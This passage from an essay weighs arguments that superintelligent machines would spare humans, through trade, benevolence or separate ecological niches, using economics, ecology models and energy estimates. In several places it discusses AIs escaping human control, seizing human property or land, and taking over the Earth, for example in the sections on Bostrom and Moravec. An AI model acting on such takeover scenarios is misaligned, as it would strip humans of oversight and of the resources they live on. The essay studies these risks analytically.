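Ana would be much safer if she owned the field. She could keep eating what it grows, or rent it out if she could buy food for less than the rent. Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and live as before. He accepts that this fails if the zone has to compete with machines for another scarce resource, such as land. But he expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, and the rents would go to humans because they own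 the land.

Humans could live well on very low wages as long as somebody enforces their property rights. Courts and police can do this while humans control them, but a superintelligence beyond human control could take their property. Machines that traded with one another might want secure property rights, and so might hesitate to weaken them by robbing humans. However, people have often kept strict property laws among themselves while taking land from outsiders.

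### What happened to horses

Horses benefited from new technology for a long time, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A horse could pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, so some people expected canals to put horses out of work. But cheaper transport led people to ship more goods, so demand for horses did not fall. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

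Then engines became good enough to replace horses at nearly everything. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak.

The post explains why comparative advantage did not save horses from being replaced by tractors. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or carry 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to carry another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but not by enough to save them.

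Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) makes the best case that humans will do better than horses did when engines replaced them. He thinks engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, whereas AI's advantage over humans varies widely between jobs, so humans and AI can both gain by specialising. People can also use new technology, whereas horses could not drive tractors. Finally, people own the AI systems and will spend much of the extra income on things other people provide, such as restaurant meals and healthcare.

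The first of these differences does not help Ana. She still cannot pay for the field, even though the machine is 100 times better than she is at programming and only twice as good at cleaning. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less if the prices of what they make fall fast enough. His other two reasons are stronger for AI that people own and direct. A superintelligence would be better than humans at running companies and finding uses for new technology, and if it had its own aims, it might not let its owners control the income.

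The horses' decline was gentler than it might have been. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of affection. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms. An indifferent machine would not have this affection for the humans it replaced.

Most of the jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse. *On comparative advantage and AGI* expects humans to keep jobs that require a human, in sport, entertainment and companionship, but says no economic law guarantees there will be enough of them. These jobs depend on customers who care that a human does the work, and most such customers are likely to be human.

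### Why people do not trade with ants

A common reply to the suggestion that a superintelligence might trade with us is that we do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or checking for smoke inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, and guesses that it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day. A human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

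People cannot force ants to do this work, and they cannot trade for it because they have no way to explain the offer. If ants could understand even "leave the kitchen and I will put some honey in the garden", the ants and the cook would both be better off.

An AI could talk to us, whereas we can't talk to ants. But ants can do things humans cannot, while Grace expects AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. We would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so humans might have some niche uses for a while.

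Even humans with no useful skills could offer to move out of a superintelligence's way. If it wanted a valley where people lived, paying them to leave might take fewer resources than fighting them. This would work only while the people could cause trouble and still had somewhere else to go.

The comparison with ants also leaves out a disadvantage of being able to communicate, which is that anyone who understands threats can be coerced. You can't threaten an ant into cleaning a pipe, but throughout history some people have used threats to make others work without pay.

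### Peace between unequal species

Stronger species often live alongside weaker ones without wiping them out. Optimists about AI sort these peaceful relations into mutualism, conflict avoidance and indifference.

In mutualism, both species benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. Humans could kill most of the world's bees but need them to pollinate crops. In conflict avoidance, each side does better by staying away than by fighting, as when a swimmer moves away from a jellyfish. Indifference is the most common relation. Most people never think about plankton, and this does most plankton no harm.

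The optimists argue that a superintelligence would probably follow the same pattern. Greater ability would make it easier to destroy humans, but also easier to avoid them or work with them, so ability alone is no reason to expect destruction. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers that a machine would be hostile because it is powerful. But it doesn't show that peace is likely, because new abilities might help much more with destroying humans than with avoiding them.

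The animal evidence is also less encouraging when we consider where the animals live. Most species that live peacefully beside humans live in places we rarely use, such as the open ocean. Species on land that people want for farms have done much worse. A rancher who burns a patch of rainforest kills the beetles in it even though he has nothing against them.

Mutualism can also be unpleasant for the weaker party. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, and many live for about six weeks in a crowded shed. House cats are also useful to humans but have fared far better under domestication, so usefulness alone doesn't determine how well the stronger party treats the weaker one.

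### Would a curious machine protect us?

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he said it would try to build a maximally curious AI. He thought such a machine would want to keep humanity because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them. Schmidhuber, who expects most AIs to move into space, also thinks they will be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that made them, at least until they understand it.

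Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity explains why this interest might end. He proposes rewarding a machine for learning to describe its observations more briefly. In simplified form, the reward is

r = B_before − B_after

where B_before is the number of bits the machine needed to describe what it had seen before it learned something new, and B_after is the number it needs afterwards. Suppose a machine watches a village and needs 1,000 bits to describe a typical day. It then notices that the baker always opens at six and the school bus always follows the same route, and gets the description down to 700 bits. Its reward is 300. Once it can't shorten the description any further, the village gives it no more reward, and it has a reason to look elsewhere.

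Even while a machine remains interested in humans, its interest may harm them. Entomologists love beetles, but they kill them and pin them to boards. Geneticists who want to know what a gene does breed mice without it and see what goes wrong. A curious machine might cause a famine to learn how a city behaves in one.

A machine that still hoped to understand humans would have a reason not to destroy all of them, but the sample it kept could be far smaller than eight billion people. Musk also compares a world with humans only to a world without them. The machine could compare humans with everything else it might build from the same resources, and it might find some of those things more interesting.

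### Lovelock and the cool planet

James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted electronic beings that would think about 10,000 times faster than humans and might see us much as we see plants. He still expected them to preserve the living world. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and living things help cool the planet, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Extreme heat would harm the machines too, so they would share organic life's interest in a cool Earth.

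This reason holds only if machines want to stay on Earth and have no easier way to cool it. The Sun brightens by roughly 1 percent every 100 million years. A shade in space that blocked 2 percent of sunlight would offset about 200 million years of brightening, and a superintelligence might find building one easier than looking after the world's forests and oceans.

Even if machines needed living things, they wouldn't need humans. Algae and forests take carbon dioxide out of the air, while humans currently add much more than they remove. Lovelock's argument is therefore a better reason to expect machines to keep algae and forests than to expect them to keep humans.

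### Stronger neighbours in the cosmos

Even if a superintelligence were the most powerful thing on Earth, it might have reason to fear something more powerful elsewhere. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings with the most influence at the largest scale. They could be distant civilisations, other superintelligences, a god, or someone running our world as a computer simulation. These beings might have norms that a new superintelligence might be wise to follow.

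The host might be able to influence a superintelligence without ever being able to reach it. Suppose the superintelligence cares about what happens in a distant galaxy that the host controls. The host could predict how the superintelligence behaves here, and treat the things it cares about in that galaxy accordingly. If the superintelligence knows this, it has a selfish reason to behave well.

Whether this protects humans depends on the norms. Bostrom doesn't claim that they favour us, and he warns against insisting that human interests must come first. The norms might give one vote to each civilisation or one to each joule of usable energy, and under the second rule humans would have almost no influence. The host might consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, they might welcome another escaped AI.

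Bostrom also suggests, more hopefully, that the host might prefer us to build an AI that shares human values. Those values are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. An AI that shared them might therefore be a better neighbour than one that always wanted more.

But we know nothing about the cosmic host. Suppose a superintelligence thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the host punishes machines that destroy their makers. If sparing humans means giving up very little, this small chance could be enough reason to spare them. However, it might see an equal chance that the host punishes machines that waste resources on their makers, and the two would roughly cancel out. *What can we say about the cosmic host* similarly argues that Bostrom's idea rests on assumptions about what aliens and superintelligences want,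 and that these assumptions need better support.

This reason might also disappear as the machine learns more. Bostrom notes that some selfish reasons to follow cosmic norms depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. For example, a superintelligence that became confident it was alone would have no reason to fear others.

### What if ants had human servants?

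A machine that wanted to help us might still do it badly, because it would have options we can't imagine. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. He assumes the ants somehow gave humans the goals the ants wanted them to have.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, and when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their tasks, not much troubled. In the second, the humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm them and release them next to the ant colonies. Ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards.

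In later memoirs, the humans follow stricter rules meant to prevent such disasters. In one, they may only give the ants information, but they can't explain an infectious fungus to them. In another, they may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

The sixth memoir shows the difference between being kept and being helped. The humans have filled Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, volcanoes and meteorites. But they treat the anthill as sacred and will not change it. The ants stay safe on Earth and never learn what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different anthills.

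In the last memoir, the humans have more freedom. A council debates what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to send some ants on spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand relativity would be very different creatures.

His comparison assumes that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above ants. He considers whether the gap might be smaller, because people can keep learning through language and culture, perhaps with help from AI. But he thinks we can't be confident that we are able to understand everything important, and points out that quantum physics is still unintuitive after a century.

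But humans may not need to understand everything a superintelligence does to guide it. The ants in the memoirs die partly because they cannot understand what a drug is for. A person with pneumonia may know nothing about how antibiotics work, but she can tell a doctor that she wants to get better and which risks she will accept.

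## The argument that machines would occupy a different niche

A superintelligence that had no reason to look after humans might also have no reason to take anything from them. Lions and sharks are both dangerous hunters, but they don't fight over prey, because lions hunt on land and sharks in the sea. Supporters of the niche claim expect machines and humans to live apart in much the same way. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

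1. Populations come into conflict over scarce resources that they both need.
2. Machines need silicon, metal and electricity, while humans need food, water and air.
3. Most of the universe suits machines but would kill humans.
4. Machines will therefore live mostly in other places and on other things, and will not compete with humans.

### Machines in space

Moravec (1993) argues in *The Age of Robots* that sunlit vacuum suits electronics and moving parts but is deadly to "the wet chemistry of organic life". In an interview on record at Elon University, he adds that robots don't need to breathe, don't become disoriented without gravity, and are easy to shield from radiation. A few robots could land on an asteroid and use its ore and sunlight to build everything else, including more robots. Moravec (1991) predicts in *The Universal Robot* that industry could move into the solar system and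 leave the Earth as "a nature preserve subsidized from space".

Schmidhuber's version relies on the quantity of resources beyond Earth. In a speech reported by TelecomTV, he points out that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects AIs to notice this and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, sending themselves by radio at the speed of light. Humans could not follow because they cannot be transmitted by radio.

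The history of life also offers a precedent. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* (2023) notes that when many-celled animals evolved, they found new ways to live, such as burrowing through the seabed. Bacteria carried on much as before, and some found a new home in the animals' guts. The article expresses hope that humans will likewise keep a niche, and that "maybe we can convince" the machines to mine the outer planets.

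That is a modest hope, and in Moravec's *The Age of Robots*, companies run by robots move into space largely because humans push them there, rather than because they prefer it. Only humans can vote, and they put high taxes on large and dangerous industrial plants on Earth. People who want to become superintelligent machines receive a payment and must leave the planet. The companies also have laws built into their software, which Moravec suggests extending to make them defend Earth against machines from elsewhere. His nature preserve therefore depends on humans keeping control of taxes and laws. If they lost that control, space would still suit machines, but nothing would stop them from using Earth as well.

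### What a niche is

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson gave the niche its standard definition in 1957. Picture a graph with one axis for every condition or resource that matters to a species, such as temperature, moisture and the size of its food. Each point on the graph is a possible environment, x. Let g(x, C) be the rate at which a small population of the species would grow in that environment when a set of competitors C is present. Then

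fundamental niche = {x : g(x, none) ≥ 0}

realised niche = {x : g(x, C) ≥ 0}

A species' fundamental niche is the set of environments in which it could maintain itself without competitors. Its realised niche is usually smaller, because it includes only the environments in which the species can maintain itself when those competitors are present.

The ecologist Joseph Connell showed the difference between where a species can live and where it does live by studying barnacles on a Scottish shore. A small species lived high on the rocks and a larger one lived lower down. When Connell removed the larger barnacles, the small ones did well on the lower rocks too, so those rocks were part of their fundamental niche. The small barnacles were normally missing there because the larger ones grew over them and prised them off. The larger species could not live on the upper rocks because it dried out at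 low tide.

The small barnacle survives because it has a strip of rock where its stronger competitor cannot live. Premises 2 and 3 describe places where machines can live and humans cannot, which would protect machines from us. To be protected from machines, humans would need a place where machines cannot live, and the premises don't identify one. Computers already run in deserts, in the tropics and near the Arctic Circle, and a superintelligence could design hardier ones. The fundamental niche of machines probably includes the asteroid belt and nearly all of our own niche.

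This doesn't make competition certain, since two species can share a place and use different resources. Whether they can do so indefinitely depends on what limits their numbers.

### Gause's experiments

In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew single-celled organisms called *Paramecium* in glass tubes and fed them a fixed ration of bacteria. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each multiplied until the ration could support no more of them. When Gause put them in the same tube, *P. aurelia* thrived and *P. caudatum* dwindled away because *P. aurelia* left it too little food, even though neither species attacked the other.

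Gause then put *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, and both survived. *P. caudatum* fed mostly on bacteria in the upper part of the tube, while *P. bursaria* ate yeast at the bottom. Each population was smaller than it would have been alone, but neither could take enough of the other's food to starve it.

Ecologists summarise such results as the principle of competitive exclusion, or Gause's law, which states that two populations limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. A limiting resource is one whose supply keeps numbers down. Cows and people both breathe oxygen, but they do not compete for it, because there is far more than either needs. Premise 1 is right about this.

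The law also has exceptions. Dozens of species of plankton live in the same water on the same few nutrients, and Hutchinson suggested that conditions change too often for any one species to displace the others. Humans could hardly count on changing conditions to protect them, because a superintelligence could cope with change better than plankton can.

In *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay written with Anthropic's model Claude, Ugo Bardi applies Gause's law to AI. He says the law requires only replicators that vary and persist at different rates, but that is closer to a description of natural selection. *P. aurelia* did not have to evolve during the experiment to starve out *P. caudatum*, and AIs would not have to evolve to crowd out humans. They would only have to be numerous and use something humans need.

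Bardi also says that AIs have entered the human niche of "symbol-manipulating creatures". But thinking in symbols is an ability, and two populations can share an ability without harming each other. This overlap harms people by lowering their wages, which Barnett thinks could fall below what they need to live.

His better argument is about land. Humans use most of the land they occupy to grow food, and AIs would probably want land for solar panels. Crops and panels both need sunlight, so they compete for the same land, as they did for Ana's field. Premise 2 obscures this competition by listing food and electricity as if they were unrelated. Bardi warns that humans risk "being paneled out", and in his most extreme case panels cover the whole planet and nothing biological survives.

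*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage from Moravec's book *Robot*, which argues that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. Moravec adds that governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

### The competition equations

How much overlap is too much? The mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed a simple model of competition that gives an answer. Applied to biology and machines, it has two equations:

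dB/dt = r_B × B × (1 − (B + αM) / K_B)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + βB) / K_M)

B is the amount of biological life and M the amount of machinery, each in its own units. dB/dt and dM/dt are their rates of change. r_B and r_M are the growth rates of each population when it is small and has no competitor. K_B and K_M are the carrying capacities, the sizes at which each population would stop growing if it were alone.

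The parameters α and β measure how much the niches of machines and biology overlap. One unit of machinery slows the growth of biology as much as α extra units of biology would, and one unit of biology slows the growth of machinery as much as β extra units of machinery would. If α is zero, machines take nothing that biology needs.

To see when biology survives, suppose that the machines have grown to their full capacity, K_M, and only a tiny remnant of biology is left. B is then close to zero, and the bracket in the first equation is 1 − αK_M / K_B. The remnant grows if this is positive, which requires

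αK_M < K_B, or α < K_B / K_M

By the same reasoning, a few machines in a world full of biology can multiply if β < K_M / K_B. When both conditions hold, neither population can eliminate the other, because each recovers whenever it becomes rare.

They settle where both brackets equal zero, so that B + αM = K_B and M + βB = K_M. Replacing M in the first of these with K_M − βB and solving for B gives

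B = (K_B − αK_M) / (1 − αβ)

and, in the same way,

M = (K_M − βK_B) / (1 − αβ)

Multiplying the two conditions gives αβ < 1, so both amounts are positive. In this model the two populations also return to these amounts after any disturbance that leaves some of each alive. If only one of the conditions holds, the population that meets it wins. If neither holds, either population can win, depending on their starting sizes and growth rates.

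The growth rates don't appear in the conditions, so copying a thousand times faster could change whether machines or biology wins only when neither condition holds. In every other case, biology's survival in the model depends on how much each unit of machinery takes from it and how many units there are.

### A small overlap with a large population

In an invented example, biology has a carrying capacity of 10, machines have one of 1,000, and each unit of biology takes up 1 unit of the machines' capacity. Biology then survives in the model only if α is below 10 / 1,000, or 0.01.

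| Cost to biology of one unit of machinery (α) | Amount of biology that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 0.009 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | None |

Biology shrinks to about half its former size when α is 0.005, since (10 − 5) / (1 − 0.005) is 5.03, and dies out when α is 0.02. In both cases, a single unit of machinery would seem to barely compete with biology.

If each unit of biology on an island of 10 square kilometres needs one square kilometre, an α of 0.005 means that each unit of machinery needs half a hectare. A thousand units of machinery would then cover half the island. If each needed 2 hectares, 500 would cover the whole island and the other 500 would not fit.

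The number of machines matters as much as the size of each one. With α still at 0.005, biology would also die out if the machines' carrying capacity doubled to 2,000. So a machine population that had coexisted harmlessly with humans for decades could become deadly by growing, even if the machines' goals and the way they work stayed the same.

Supporters of the niche claim can reasonably reply that machines in space should not count. Suppose the Earth has room for 400 units of machinery with an α of 0.02. They take up 8 of biology's 10 units of capacity and leave it with about 2. If another 10,000 units in the asteroid belt took nothing from the Earth, biology would still have about 2. Schmidhuber's enormous numbers of robots are therefore no threat in themselves. But if each of those 10,000 units took even 0.001 units of biology's capacity, through metals shipped from the Earth or sunlight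 blocked on its way there, together they would use up all 10.

α also covers more than the materials that go into a machine. It includes the land that machines stand on, the heat they give off and anything they do to the air or water. A factory that uses no fish can still kill every fish in a river by warming it. Its owner could truthfully say that the factory and the fish have different diets.

Among other simplifications, the model treats all living things as one population, though grass and bacteria would outlast humans in many planetary disasters. It also keeps α constant, whereas machines that cared about humans could move their panels or stop building more. So the model can't predict what a superintelligence would do. But it does show that "machines will not harm us" doesn't follow from "machines need different things", because harm depends on the total effect of all the machines.

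### Bardi's treeline

Bardi doesn't expect the worst case, because he thinks humans might have a refuge. Trees usually outcompete grass by shading it, but above a certain height on a mountain the cold stops trees from growing, so grass grows unshaded. He suggests there could be a similar "treeline" between humans and AIs.

Solar panels work best in flat, dry, sunny places such as the Sahara and the Atacama, where few people have ever lived. They do worse in rainforests, under monsoon clouds and in the far north. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. He expects most AIs to leave for orbit, where the Sun always shines, and to keep only some panels and mines on the ground.

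This is the right kind of argument, because it depends on some places suiting humans better than machines. But a tree can't grow at all above the treeline, however much it would gain from the light, while a solar panel under clouds only produces less power. Germany is cloudy and far from any desert, yet it is one of the world's largest producers of solar power. The boundary for solar panels also depends on where they are worth building, so it can move when panels get cheaper or the good sites run out.

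The machines would not have to depend on sunlight either. Bardi suggests that humans in the north could get their electricity from wind and underground heat. If so, machines there could use the same sources.

Even in his peaceful outcome, humans lose a competition with AIs for minerals. He expects AIs to mine whatever humans have left in the ground, leaving people to recycle the ruins of the old civilisation. Human technology and population probably decline, though he thinks this can happen gradually and without killing. Some readers might be content with such a life, but humans would still lose a great deal.

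Bardi ends by saying that AIs will be merciful, because superior beings have to be. This is the benevolence claim, and he calls this part of the essay highly speculative. He also says that living in separate niches doesn't determine whether two species befriend or ignore each other, so his hope of friendship needs a separate argument about what AIs would want.

### Why better places elsewhere may not be enough

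Premise 3 is true. Nearly all the metal and sunlight in the solar system is beyond Earth. But the argument also requires that machines with access to better places would not use the worse ones as well.

Animals often use both good and poor habitats. Around 1970 the ecologists Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas described how animals that are free to move should spread themselves between the two. The first arrivals take the better habitat. As it fills, each newcomer gets less there, until an empty place in the poorer habitat is just as good.

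Suppose that space provides 100 units of energy a day and the Earth provides 10, and that the machines in each place share its energy equally. If there are 110 machines, 100 will end up in space and 10 on Earth, with one unit each, because any machine that then moved would get less. Space attracts ten times as many machines, but those on Earth still use all the energy there.

The result changes if moving takes a lot of energy. Lifting material off the Earth does, so machines already among the asteroids might use less energy going on to the next asteroid than coming back. But the energy needed for launch also works against humans, because machines start out on Earth and have to build many factories, mines and power stations here before they can leave.

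The machines might also never fill the better habitat. Space is so large that they could expand for a very long time without running short, and meanwhile the Earth might not be worth the trouble. Moravec partly agrees, but in his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* he predicts that as machines spread, they will have less and less undeveloped territory, and their success will depend increasingly on making better use of the matter and space they already have.

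Moravec, who did the most to describe a separate home for machines, did not think the separation would last. In a 1995 interview on record at Elon University, he said that machines in space would develop faster than those on Earth, which have to satisfy human customers and laws, and that sooner or later they would want the Earth for themselves. He doubted that humans would survive this for long, although he expected the takeover to be quick and painless.

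*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* gives another reason to doubt this argument. Schmidhuber predicts that many people will build self-improving AIs with many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. The AIs would compete, and the available resources would help determine which became dominant. Even if most of them left for the asteroids, humans would still have to deal with any that stayed.

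### What happened to species that met humans

Humans have lived beside millions of other species, most of which eat different things and live in different ways. We can therefore check how well occupying a different niche has protected them from a more intelligent species.

Bardi's main example is the other human species. At least five kinds of human, including Neanderthals, were alive 50,000 years ago, and only ours is left. He thinks our ancestors lived so similarly to the others that they left them no room, rather than exterminating them. Nobody knows how much competition contributed to the decline, and the Neanderthals did not vanish completely, since most people outside Africa have some Neanderthal ancestors. On Bardi's reading, the case mildly supports the claim that machines would occupy a different niche, because machines differ from us far more than Neanderthals did and their needs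 should overlap less with ours.

The optimist says chimpanzees and bonobos survived because humans have no interest in living in trees in a hot, wet forest. The same is true of gorillas, which live mostly on leaves, stems and fruit that few people would want to eat. All these apes still exist, which supports his argument. Their different diet has slowed their decline, but all of them are endangered because people hunt them, clear their forests for farms and timber, and pass on diseases.

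The mountain gorilla population in the Virunga mountains fell to about 250 around 1980 and had risen to about 600 by 2016. The gorillas' niche had not changed. They recovered because some people wanted them to. Rangers had begun to guard them, vets treated the sick ones, and tourists paid to see them. Optimists about a machine's motives can cite this case, but it does not support the niche claim.

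Ants are the optimist's best example. In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion of them, and that they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. People often pour concrete over ant nests without thinking about it, and the ants come up through the cracks. Ants survive this because they are tiny, breed quickly and can live on crumbs. Humans are more like gorillas than ants in these respects, because we are large, have few children and need a lot of land to feed ourselves.

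The large animals of the last ice age fared much worse. Most of the big mammals of Australia and the Americas, including giant wombats and ground sloths, died out in the millennia after humans arrived. Researchers still disagree about how much was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate. Humans ate these animals, and machines would have no wish to eat us, but a species can also die out because it loses its food. That probably happened to the sabre-toothed cats, which few people can have hunted for meat.

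Moravec's preferred example, from South America, gives little support to his statement that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". In the passage that Joy quotes, he says that after a land bridge joined the two American continents, northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. According to the fossil record, the decline was slower and less clear-cut. The marsupials' large predatory relatives had mostly disappeared before the big northern cats arrived. About a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, one of them as far north as Canada.

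Species that lost their habitat are the hardest cases for the niche claim. The Xerces blue was a small butterfly that lived in the sand dunes of San Francisco. Its caterpillars ate wild plants that no human wanted, so it didn't compete with people for food. People built houses on the dunes, almost all of them presumably unaware that the butterfly existed, and by the early 1940s it was extinct.

Large numbers don't always help either. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts, some probably containing trillions of insects, covered the sky over the American plains. About thirty years later the species was gone. The leading explanation is that settlers ploughed and watered the mountain valleys where the locusts laid their eggs between outbreaks. The farmers hated the locusts for eating their crops, but they seem to have destroyed them by accident, on a small part of the land the swarms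 covered. An average effect as small as 0.005 can still wipe out a species if it falls on the one place the species needs to survive.

Bacteria, the Scientific American article's precedent for peaceful coexistence, have also harmed other microbes without competing with them for food. More than two billion years ago, some bacteria began to live on sunlight and water and gave off oxygen as waste. The oxygen was poisonous to many of the existing microbes, and over many millions of years it changed the air of the whole planet. Descendants of the older microbes still live in deep mud and in animals' guts, where the oxygen doesn't reach them.

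## Would machines leave the Earth alone?

Whether humans and machines can coexist depends on the total resources the machines use, as the competition equations showed. In 2026 data centres still use a very small share of the world's energy, land and water, but that share is growing quickly.

### What data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, about the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. Some of it powers services other than AI, such as banking and photo storage. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, and by 50 percent in those built for AI. Total electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

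The electricity that data centres use is about 0.27 percent of the energy the world used in 2022. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put that total at 180,000 TWh, including the fuel people burn in cars and boilers.

Totals for land, water and metals are harder to find, but rough estimates are also small. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of its site, averaged over day and night, so running every data centre on solar farms would take about 5,500 square kilometres, or 1/9,000 of the world's farmland. If every data centre evaporated 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for cooling, they would use about 1 cubic kilometre a year in total, compared with the roughly 4,000 that humans take from rivers, lakes and wells.

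To estimate the metal needed, we can start by counting racks, which are cabinets of computers about the size of a large refrigerator. A modern AI rack draws about 120 kilowatts (van Berkel, 2026, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*), so 55 GW would power about 460,000 of them. At 2 tonnes each, they would weigh less than a million tonnes in total, while the world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. But some of the materials are much scarcer than steel. Governments have restricted trade in minerals that advanced power electronics need, and the IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

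These small totals are concentrated in a few places. The largest data centre under construction in 2025 would use as much electricity as 2 million households, according to slides from the IEA (2025). In Britain, developers have proposed 140 data centres that could together need 50 GW, more than the country's peak demand of about 45 GW (IET, *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*). Many of these may never open. In the United States, developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas power stations, so they have to compete with other buyers for gas turbines.

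So far these are disputes between people. A council can refuse permission for a data centre, and a company has to pay for the electricity it uses. A superintelligence outside human control might build without permission and take electricity without paying.

### Twenty-one doublings

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which warms the planet and feeds nearly everything alive. That is about 2.2 million times the power data centres use, so their use would have to double about 21 times to match it.

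The table shows how long this would take at four growth rates, starting from 2025. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of about 14 percent a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years to match today's world energy use | Years to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years to match all absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (all electricity, 2025) | 23 years | 200 | 340 | 490 |
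| 14% (IEA projection to 2030) | 5.2 years | 44 | 74 | 110 |
| 17% (data centres, 2025) | 4.4 years | 38 | 64 | 93 |
| 50% (AI data centres, 2025) | 1.7 years | 15 | 25 | 36 |

These are extrapolations, not forecasts. If a bacterium and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth within two days, but bacteria run out of food long before that.

Data centres already face shortages. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines and memory. Money is another limit. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. If investment doubled each time data centres did, then after eight doublings it would be about $100 trillion a year, close to the world's current economic output. To grow much further, the machines would have to make the economy far larger, for example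 by building power stations and factories without human workers.

Greater efficiency may not stop the growth. According to the IEA, the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Total use still rose because more people used AI, and some new uses, such as making videos, take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, expects the same in an economy of superintelligent firms with few legal limits. Competition would favour the fastest-growing firms, so firms would put whatever they saved through efficiency into further growth.

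A superintelligence could probably get past many of today's bottlenecks, but it might not try. If it had a small task and no use for more computers, it would have no reason to double anything 21 times.

### Heat

Machines would have a problem with heat long before they used as much energy as the Earth absorbs. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The Earth radiates more when it is warmer, so extra heat from machines would warm it until it radiated energy as fast as it gained it.

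Balbi and Lingam use a simple model of this balance. It can be written as

ΔT = T × [(1 + Q / F)^¼ − 1]

where ΔT is the warming, T is the Earth's present average temperature (about 288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the extra heat per square metre, and F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. The fourth root appears because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature.

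F, the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun, is about 240 watts per square metre. If machines released 1 percent as much heat, or 2.4 watts per square metre, they would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C. Ten percent would warm it by about 7°C. If they released as much heat as F, the average temperature would be about 70°C. The model probably understates the warming, because it gives 0.36°C for an extra 1.2 watts per square metre, while more detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C.

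All human energy use today releases only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. Extra heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would be almost as large as the whole human greenhouse effect so far, and it would continue even if nobody burned fossil fuel. Balbi and Lingam calculate that if a civilisation's energy use grew by about 1 percent a year, its planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

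The source of the energy matters. A fusion reactor releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in atoms as energy. Power beamed from solar panels in space also adds heat, because most of that sunlight would have missed the Earth. Pueyo points out that both face the same limit.

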